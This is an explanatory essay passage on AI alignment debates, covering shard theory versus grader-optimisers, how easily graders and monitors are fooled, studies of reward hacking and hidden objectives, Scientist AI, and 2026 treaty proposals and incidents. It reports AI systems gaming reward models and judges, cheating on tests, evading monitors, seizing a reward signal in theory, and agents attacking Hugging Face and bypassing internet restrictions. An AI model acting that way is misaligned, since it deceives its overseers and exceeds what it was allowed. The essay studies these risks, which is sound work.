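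Training begins with a network that has learned to predict large amounts of data and so already has some concept of a diamond. It then learns to imitate people in a simulation, and after that it gets a reward whenever it reaches a diamond. Each reward strengthens whatever led the network to the diamond. Turner hopes the rewards will mostly strengthen simple influences on its decisions that use its existing concept of a diamond, such as a tendency to approach nearby diamonds. He calls these influences shards. As the agent becomes able to plan, the shards steer its planning. Once it understands its own training, it tries to avoid any change that would lead to fewer diamonds.

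He thinks values of this kind can survive a lot of error. Someone who loves sweets has thousands of small related habits, and would still love sweets after losing the habit of salivating at the word. A utility function that an agent maximises over all plans is much more fragile, because a single overrated plan can decide the outcome.

Nate Soares replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He expected this training to produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds, and he doubted that the aim would survive the further training that made it intelligent. Turner answered that an agent which decides mainly by counting diamonds would reject new goals that led to fewer of them, though he conceded that the process could go wrong in some of the ways Soares described. His answer applies only once the agent is clever enough to protect its aim, while Soares's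 doubts also cover the training before that point.

Another critic pointed to mistakes in the labels. Suppose people reward the agent 10,000 times, but in 100 of those cases they mistake glass for a diamond. An agent that seeks diamonds would receive 9,900 of the rewards, while one that seeks whatever the labellers take for diamonds would receive all 10,000. Training would slightly favour the second agent, which is close to a grader-optimiser. Turner's plan depends on the diamond shard becoming strong before the agent has an accurate model of the labellers.

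### The objections of Byrnes and Shah

Byrnes argued that Turner had removed the conflict inside the agent but left one between the agent and the programmer. A programmer who wants diamonds can leave the judging to a grader, and the agent may then exploit the difference between the programmer's idea of a diamond and the grader's. If the programmer instead trains an agent to want diamonds, the agent's own idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. If it then fills warehouses with something that only it regards as diamond, it has found a clever way to get what it wants, but the programmer sees an exploit. Byrnes also thought that Turner's objections applied mostly to simple graders that never change.

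Rohin Shah made the similar but more general argument that a capable agent selects its plans very strongly, so the results will be bad if it selects for something slightly wrong. The danger is that a grader-optimiser tricks its grader, or that training instils the wrong values in an agent that has its own. Shah imagined an almost-value-child, who values challenging work and so signs up for harder and harder courses while his marks get worse.

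He also questioned whether a small gap between ratings and values has to be so harmful, since a flawed grader is good enough if the actor can't exploit its flaws. Turner answered that an agent with Shah's present values would probably do well despite their imperfections, but that if an agent maximised Shah's ratings, one badly overrated plan would be enough to ruin everything. This reply is strong if the actor can search an exponentially large set of plans, but weak if it considers only a few hundred. In the experiments on overoptimisation, for example, answers got better for a while before they got worse.

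Shah was worried that the agent would gain the wrong habits, not that it would lose one of its thousands of small ones. If the agent holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera and the trainers reward it by mistake, it may learn to want pictures. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may end up covering the universe in quartz.

Charles Foster, who defended Turner in the discussion, put the case for value-child as a count of what has to go right. With a grader-optimiser, people must give the actor the intended aim (high ratings) and must also build a grader that it can't exploit. With value-child they only have to give it the intended aim. Shah thought the count was misleading because both tasks depend on judging accurately what an AI is doing. A line of probability makes the disagreement clearer:

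$$P(\text{both succeed}) = P(\text{right aim})\times P(\text{sound grader}\mid\text{right aim})$$

Suppose people have a 30 per cent chance of instilling the aim they intended. Value-child then succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A grader-optimiser also depends on the second factor, so if that is 50 per cent, it succeeds only 15 per cent of the time. But if people can instil the right aim only when they are already very good at judging the AI's behaviour, the second factor might be 90 per cent. The grader-optimiser would then succeed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for value-child.

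Value-child needs good judgement from his trainers while he is still weak, but a grader-optimiser needs a sound grader for as long as it runs, even after it has become much more intelligent. Shah replied that a good grader would refuse to let the actor become more intelligent until the grader had caught up. Shah also argued that value-child isn't safe as he grows either, since many people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains. Foster still preferred value-child, because a grader-optimiser has no wish for its restraints to hold, but he agreed with Shah that the choice wasn't obvious. Shah leaned towards a grader for work where people don't yet know what they want and would like an AI to follow a process they trust.

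Turner also wrote a rough program for a diamond-seeking agent. The agent suggests five changes to its current plan, accepts a change if its diamond shard predicts more diamonds, and repeats. Shah was surprised, because this looked to him like an ordinary search for a high score. After 1,000 rounds the agent could have rated 5,000 versions of the plan and kept the changes that its shard overrated. Turner defines a grader-optimiser by what it wants, so this agent isn't one, but it can still end up with an overrated plan if it searches long enough. Value-child is safer only if he also limits his search, and he needs to understand his own mistakes well enough to know when to stop.

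### Whether graders can resist attack

Much of the dispute would go away if graders were hard to fool. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a survey by FAR.AI, examined how much their vulnerability matters for common safety methods, most of which use a helper system to train or check the main one. It rated how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit the helper, based on the researchers' own judgement.

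| What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives rewards, as a reward model does | Medium | High | High |
| Helps a person oversee and reward the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Supplies behaviour to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitates people, then improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

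Turner's proposal in effect reduces an agent's incentive to exploit its grader without reducing its ability to do so. The survey gives good reasons not to count on agents lacking that ability. Its best example is an attack on KataGo, a Go program far better than any human player. Researchers trained an attacking program with less than 14 per cent of the computing used for KataGo, and it beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games. They had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since the point of the game is to resist an opponent. Letting KataGo search further ahead made it harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo looked at 10 million positions before each move. A 2024 follow-up study tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained attackers could still beat each one.

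The survey concluded that no machine learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. It gave a 20 per cent chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, 45 per cent that they would solve it afterwards, and 35 per cent that they never would. The problem would count as solved if nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if an AI could still be tricked into a slightly bad trade.

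Later work hasn't changed this picture much. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that language models used to judge answers often accepted a single colon, or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", as a correct answer. They had noticed the problem when a model in training stopped solving anything and wrote only openings of this kind. The model had found these by trial and error, without needing to understand the judge. The researchers then trained a new judge on such examples, and it rejected nearly all of them. A stronger search, however, would look for faults that this training didn't cover.

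Also in 2025, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences for language models, some of which used a second model to screen text. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. By adapting its attacks to each defence, the group got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests did better. They withstood thousands of hours of attempts by invited testers, though a later public challenge produced one general method of getting round them. A monitor can also fail when nobody is trying to fool it, as with the one that would have missed the Mythos 5 breach.

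Developers can therefore make a grader much harder to fool, which helps against a weak actor. But none of this work comes close to producing a grader that would be safe against an actor more intelligent than its developers. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading both extremely hard and unnecessary. The evidence supports him on the difficulty, but whether robust grading is unnecessary depends on what trained agents turn out to want.

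### Telling values from score-chasing

An agent's ordinary behaviour can't show which aim it has, because evaluation-child and value-child act alike as long as good work gets the best ratings. Researchers need situations where the possible aims lead to different choices. Suppose a program scores a robot by counting diamonds through a camera, and the robot knows that a certain striped pattern makes the program return a huge number. The robot can do one of three things.

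| Option | Real diamonds | Score | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a diamond where the camera can't see it | 1 | 0 | An agent that wants diamonds |
| Show the camera a photograph of 50 diamonds | 0 | 50 | An agent that wants things that look like diamonds |
| Show the camera the striped pattern | 0 | 1,000,000 | A grader-optimiser |

The second row is Shah's almost-value-child. A test with only the first two options would confuse it with a grader-optimiser, although the remedies differ. Better training examples might correct the almost-value-child's idea of a diamond, but they wouldn't stop a grader-optimiser from wanting the score. The test also fails if an agent suspects that researchers are watching and picks the first option to please them.

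In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to resemble a grader-optimiser. They had it read invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, which supposedly score recipes higher for including chocolate, for example, and rewarded it for exploiting most of these quirks. The model also began to exploit quirks it had only read about, so it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, based on what it believed about them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden aim. The fourth, the only team without access to the model's internals and training data, did not. The experiment shows that training can produce such an agent, but not that this happens by accident.

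Evidence from ordinary models is mixed on whether they aim at a grader's score. In ImpossibleBench, which resembles the robot test, leading models often chose the score over the instructions. METR concluded that o3 had learned during training to cheat, which fits Turner's view that rewards build habits that persist without the rewards. This is little reassurance, though, because the habit o3 learned was exploiting graders.

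Other studies suggest that what a model learns depends on the reasons behind its rewarded actions. In 2025 Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks during training, and it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work in unrelated tests. When they told the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. In the same year, Turner and several colleagues encouraged a model to cheat, threw away every answer in which it had done so, and trained it on the remaining honest answers without the encouragement. It then cheated more often than before. The reasoning behind the honest answers had often dwelt on how to pass the tests, and training had strengthened that reasoning too.

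This result counts against both designs, because perfect grading of the answers still taught the model to think about the tests. It also supports Foster and Shah's shared view that people will probably have to judge an AI's reasons as well as its results. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face show why the reasons matter. They seemed interested in the scorer, as a grader-optimiser would be, but an agent that simply wanted to complete its task might also have wondered what counted as completing it. Rerunning the exercise after convincing the agents that nobody would compute a score would help to separate the two explanations.

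## The case for not building the optimiser

Turner hoped to train agents that would have no reason to fool a grader. In 2016 Yudkowsky had set a stricter standard, which he calls the omnipotence test. An AI should stay harmless even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. People who accept this test and doubt that anyone can build a powerful optimiser that passes it have a reason not to build one, though the test itself doesn't forbid building optimisers.

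### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, compares an AI to rocket software. If NASA's engineers found that an alignment of four planets would make the engines explode, they would fix the program even if the next alignment were a century away, because a failure in one odd case shows that the program handles some general case wrongly. Likewise, he argues, if an AI searches for a way to hurt people or get round a security measure, its design is faulty even if everyone expects the search to find nothing. The programmers chose how to use the computer's time and could have chosen differently.

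Under this rule, a safety argument can't depend on guesses about what the AI is unable to do. For example, programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that the gains will come slowly enough for someone to react. Yudkowsky would prefer an AI that detects a gain itself and pauses until somebody approves it. The security exercises of 2026 broke the rule, because they were harmless only while the models couldn't reach a real network.

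AIXI, a mathematical design for a general intelligence by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, clearly fails the test. It chooses whatever actions bring the most reward, and Hutter imagined its programmers would control the reward signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. A weak version might behave well for years because it had no opportunity to seize the signal, but its design would favour doing so all along.

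Yudkowsky accepts physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defence. He explains why in *AI safety mindset* with a story about a password. A builder locks a computer in a fortress and proves that its program answers "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to every other. The proof is valid but doesn't cover timing. The program checks one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who measures the delays can find the letters one by one. For a password of 20 lower-case letters, that takes at most 520 different guesses, each repeated to average out noise, instead of up to 2 × 10²⁸.

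He concludes that people can't rely on outwitting an opponent much cleverer than they are, and that "The winning move is not to play." In 2017 he meant this as design advice that developers should never create an AI they would have to outwit, and he saw much of alignment research as a way to avoid creating one. He campaigned for a worldwide ban only later.

One objection to the test is that useful things often fail it. Few people would be safe with unlimited power, and society copes because nobody has it. Extra care also costs money, and Yudkowsky concedes that fixing every exotic fault might be a poor use of resources for a word processor. Hay could apply the test to AIXI because Hutter had written the whole design as a formula, but nobody can run it on the trained networks that companies build, which have no such formula to read.

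### Correcting objectives as faults appear

In 2019 several AI researchers debated instrumental convergence online. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought the danger was easy to manage. He wrote that developers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way to add terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared. Francesca Rossi of IBM agreed that somebody could easily build a coffee-fetching machine with the wrong values, but asked why anyone would.

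LeCun's method is the one Dantzig used on his diet. Ben Pace, who helped to run LessWrong, replied in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that it works only if people notice a fault in time. By the time staff find a security hole in a government computer, an intruder may already be inside and working against them. Pace argued that AI research aims to create optimisers more powerful than any that exist now, so a slightly faulty AI could be like a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can fall. Anyone who patches one fault and then relaxes is assuming that no such optimiser is looking for the next one.

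Pace also doubted that understanding a system slightly better makes it much safer. If prison guards start watching one office block, the prisoners will do good work there and dig their tunnel under another. Similarly, researchers who learn to read part of a network can make it more useful, while any harmful planning moves to the parts they can't read. The analogy assumes that the network already contains something that wants to escape, which is the point in dispute.

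Rohin Shah, whose earlier comments had prompted the post, accepted that people facing a powerful adversary need security, but he thought they should avoid creating one. People might agree not to build certain systems, or capable AIs might lack explicit goals. Human abilities might grow along with the machines', so that no AI was ever far ahead. Or researchers might make a slightly superhuman AI safe and use it to help design the next. Developers would still need very low rates of failure, because a chance mistake could create an adversary, but their safeguards wouldn't have to withstand an attack from the start. Shah said all this assumed gradual progress, and that a sudden jump would make him much less optimistic.

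Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that MIRI agreed with Shah that nobody should build a powerful adversarial optimiser in any context, but that Yudkowsky, unlike Shah, didn't think it was easy to avoid. Bensinger argued that a system that searches hard enough to be useful will consider strange and extreme options, where a written objective is most likely to be wrong. In his view, developers therefore have to find a balance between a dangerous system and a useless one. MIRI hoped to do this with systems that couldn't think about anything outside their task, while Shah preferred systems that were trying to do what people wanted.

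Shah agreed that a design that survived sudden jumps would be better, but it would take much longer to develop, and he wasn't sure there was time. He hoped that AIs would first fail in ways people could survive, and that developers would learn from these failures. The breaches of 2026 were failures of this kind, and developers' attempts to learn from them have had mixed results. In simulations, Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

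### The arithmetic of repeated use

Shah's very low failure rates have to be lower than they may sound, because people use an optimiser many times. If each query has an independent chance *p* of containing an incorrect input that leads to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* queries is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per query | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 1 million queries |
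|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

If any wrong query causes a catastrophe, a team that gets 99.9 per cent of its queries right will probably cause one within 1,000 queries. To keep the total risk over those 1,000 queries under 1 per cent, it can get only about one query in 100,000 wrong. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate from tests alone, it would need to run about 300,000 test queries in a row without a mistake, and a mistake during testing would have to be harmless.

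The team could also ask fewer questions. Ten queries at the original error rate carry a total risk of about 1 per cent. This is a reasonable plan for a research group with one very hard problem, but not for a company that sells answers.

The result also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the team has misunderstood the problem, in which case 1 per cent of its queries are catastrophic, and otherwise none are. The average error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a catastrophe in 1,000 queries is only 10 per cent. Many real mistakes are shared like this. The missing limit on salt, for example, affected every menu Dantzig's computer produced. But shared mistakes weaken backups. Two reviewers who each miss one error in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but one in 100 if they miss the same errors.

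The calculation should count only errors that nobody catches and nobody can undo. If reviewers stop 99 per cent of catastrophic answers, the risk over 1,000 queries falls from 63 to 1 per cent. It falls by the same amount if 99 per cent of the damage is reversible. However, the reviewers' success rate is hard to rely on when the search is strong, because the search may favour errors that they miss, as in Armstrong's siren worlds. The calculation is therefore a good argument against repeatedly delegating decisions that nobody can check or reverse, but it gives little reason to avoid optimisers in general.

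### Replacing the optimiser with a predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose replacing AI agents with Scientist AI, a system that only predicts. They think a system needs intelligence, goals and enough possible actions to pursue those goals to be dangerous in the way they fear. Removing any one of the three should prevent that danger. Scientist AI would have no goals, and as an extra precaution its only action would be to give probabilities.

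It would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Each theory *T* gets a weight according to how well it explains the data *D* and how short it is:

$$P(T\mid D)\;\propto\;2^{-L(T)}\,P(D\mid T)$$

where *L* is the theory's length in bits. The probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* is then an average over all the theories:

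$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,P(Y\mid X,T)$$

Suppose the system has to decide whether another AI may run a command on some machine. Two theories fit the evidence equally well: either the machine is a mock-up and the command is harmless, or the machine is real and the command will damage it. If the second theory takes three more bits to state, it gets one-eighth of the first one's weight, so the probability of damage is one in nine. If the limit on the risk of damage is 1 per cent, the system would block the command, whereas a system that adopted the more likely theory would allow it. Mythos 5 made roughly this mistake when it explained away the signs that its targets were real.

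Bengio and colleagues propose using the system in this way as a guardrail for AI agents. They also want it to suggest scientific hypotheses and experiments, and to help researchers build more capable AI safely. In principle, the system has a single correct answer to every question, so more computing power should bring it closer to that answer. They contrast this with current AI, which in some experiments has become more prone to deception as developers trained it with more computing power.

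*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two rules for training. The first is that the data record a claim in a text only as something somebody claimed. If an article says that a drug works, the system has to estimate separately whether it does. The system should then learn to explain what people write without imitating it. The second rule is that training never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer. Developers train it on a fixed set of data, and they can't choose between versions by the effects of their predictions.

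A prediction can still influence events. The 2026 design calculates how the world would respond to each possible prediction, then looks for one that would be accurate after people read it. For the imaginary company in the experiment with the counterfactual oracle, that prediction is 10.5, which the oracle was designed not to give. If several predictions would be accurate, a separate program chooses between them by explicit, audited rules. People could therefore act on this design's answers, unlike the counterfactual oracle's, but they would have to trust the rules and the guardrail.

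### What the safety argument proves

The main theorem gives a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\times R$$

Suppose a huge number of networks with random settings were grouped by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is hard, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can calculate either in practice.

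They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

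They offer this only as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the errors being independent. Correlation makes it less likely that any error will occur, but far more likely that they all will. If a single hidden cause could produce all 10,000 errors, the relevant figure is the chance of that cause, which could be one in 100. A mesa-optimiser, the learned search process that some researchers fear training will produce, would be such a cause. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training would favour one that caused harm. That is plausible, but it is an assumption of the theorem. They suggest searching trained networks for dangerous mesa-optimisers, and note that this could disprove the assumption but not prove it.

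Small risks can also add up as the system is used. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. (The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the chance of harm starts at 1 per cent. If 50 answers each add just under 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 148 and the chance of harm rises to about 60 per cent, even though every answer passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say a working system would also need a limit on the total.

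The theorem concerns only hidden goals in the predictor itself. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, explains in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It therefore wouldn't cover a table that listed vinegar as free of water.

### Progress and pressure in 2026

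In January 2026 Bengio was much more hopeful than he had been three years earlier. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he was convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. LawZero published its safety argument in July and announced later that month that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and test parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). But much of the design exists only on paper. The July paper lists requirements for the program that sorts claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished algorithm, and it leaves the main experiments to future work.

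In a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio explained that the attack on Hugging Face had led LawZero to turn to shorter-term goals, because he now expected serious trouble sooner. LawZero wants to demonstrate a way of training AI that doesn't lead to reward hacking. Bengio compared current training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while trying to catch speeders with detectors. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there.

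Even a perfect predictor wouldn't remove the search. A drug company could ask it for the chance that each of a million molecules will work and then pick the highest. The company would then be running an optimiser, with the predictor's estimates as its objective. Scientist AI has a partial defence against the optimizer's curse because it is meant to give Bayesian estimates, as Smith and Winkler recommend. These already allow for the chance that a high value is a lucky error. But a real system could only approximate such estimates, and a wide search would favour options whose value the system had overestimated.

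People could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result, as Bengio and his colleagues described in 2025. This is close to Veedrac's story about paperclips. Bengio and his colleagues propose having a second copy of the system check each question and answer for danger, but they also say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

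If Branwen's argument about tools is right, companies will want this agent. Infobae reports that most leading companies are still pursuing agents, and LawZero itself says its current research includes agents built on its predictor. Such agents may well be safer than today's, since a separate system would check what they do. But the original case for Scientist AI was that people could get most of the benefits without agents, and commercial pressure makes that position hard to keep.

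### Forbidding the optimiser

Other people want governments to prohibit the most powerful systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They therefore want an international treaty that stops every country from building one. Their case includes the argument that powerful search is itself dangerous and their view that nobody knows how to aim it.

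*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests wording for such a treaty. Its drafters stress that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), developed at MIRI, is a fuller proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. Much of the agreement concerns verification, because the two countries don't trust each other. Member countries would keep current AI applications that are safe. The halt would last until development could continue without the risk of a catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is a shorter version for general readers.

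The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is much less detailed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and tens of thousands of others signed it. It has no rules for enforcement, which probably helped people with very different politics agree on it.

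This kind of ban would also replace part of Yudkowsky's older strategy. In 2021 he discussed a plan to stop other developers with microscopic machines designed by an AI. That plan required the first team to succeed with the kind of optimiser he considered most dangerous. A treaty would instead give the task of stopping developers to governments, which are less capable than such an optimiser but already exist.

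### Defining what to ban

A law against all optimisers would be absurd, since it would forbid the simplex method. The Statement avoids this by concentrating on systems that greatly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. But inspectors can't measure a system's abilities before it exists, and by then it may be too late. The treaty proposals therefore limit computing power, which inspectors can measure.

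Limiting computing power limits danger only indirectly, and developers would have a strong incentive to get more ability out of the permitted amount. The book suggests that international monitoring might begin with anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. In practice, eight such chips can do roughly 10²³ operations a year. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the eight chips about 200 years. But if better methods halved the work every year, then after eight years the same chips could do the job in less than a year. GPT-4 is weak by the standards of 2026, but the same calculation applies to larger systems.

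This is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Their ban covers work that leads towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second kind presumably includes methods for training large models on ordinary computers. Ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres, and many have harmless uses. It is also hard to define which chips should count, because some desktop graphics cards come within about a factor of three of data-centre chips. The draft treaty would leave that decision to a technical body.

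A limit on training might also prevent Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI. It is supposed to become safer with more computing power, but a treaty that limits computing power would restrict predictors as much as agents. Bengio may accept this restriction, since he told CBS News that stopping the advance is most urgent in the computing used to train the next generation of models. An exception for predictors would require inspectors to tell them from agents, and a user can turn a predictor into an agent with a short program.

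### Competitors and forgone benefits

A company that stops while others continue may achieve little. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The combined risk is 9.6 per cent, and it falls only to 7.8 per cent if one company stops. The risk could rise if the company that stops is the most careful one and its staff and customers move to the others. Bengio and colleagues concluded in 2025 that only global coordination can solve this problem, and they hoped that a safer way to get the benefits would make coordination easier.

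Countries would be tempted to cheat on a treaty, since one that cheated while the others complied could gain a large advantage. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. In 2019 Shah thought that an agreement not to build general AI might be feasible if the world believed such AI would probably kill everyone. He thought an agreement was unlikely if the evidence suggested that a system would work but might fail. Whether an agreement is feasible therefore depends partly on how convincing the case for danger is, and experts still disagree about that.

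Not building the optimiser also has drawbacks. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind justifies pursuing general AI by its potential to cure diseases and solve climate change. Bengio answered that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth it if another version of the same AI killed billions of people. He also thinks this is a false choice, because many of the benefits don't require agents.

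About 60 million people die each year. If a powerful AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would result in 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so counting only those now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. But the delay helps only if it makes AI safer, which depends on whether researchers would make progress without access to more powerful systems. It also prolongs exposure to other dangers that AI might reduce, as Shah pointed out in 2019.

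### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can stop training, at least briefly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. When another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions in September, the company announced a wider pause, which Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

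These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. However, each company chose to pause in response to a particular failure and kept the right to resume. A prohibition would have to last for years and bind companies that had done nothing wrong.

The calls for wider action were mostly about how fast AI should be developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that it didn't need to. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and the accord he signed with six technology companies at the end of September was voluntary.

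Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. An agreement like MIRI's would need this kind of contact between the two governments, but it would also need limits on training and inspectors to enforce them. Meanwhile, development continued, and by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.
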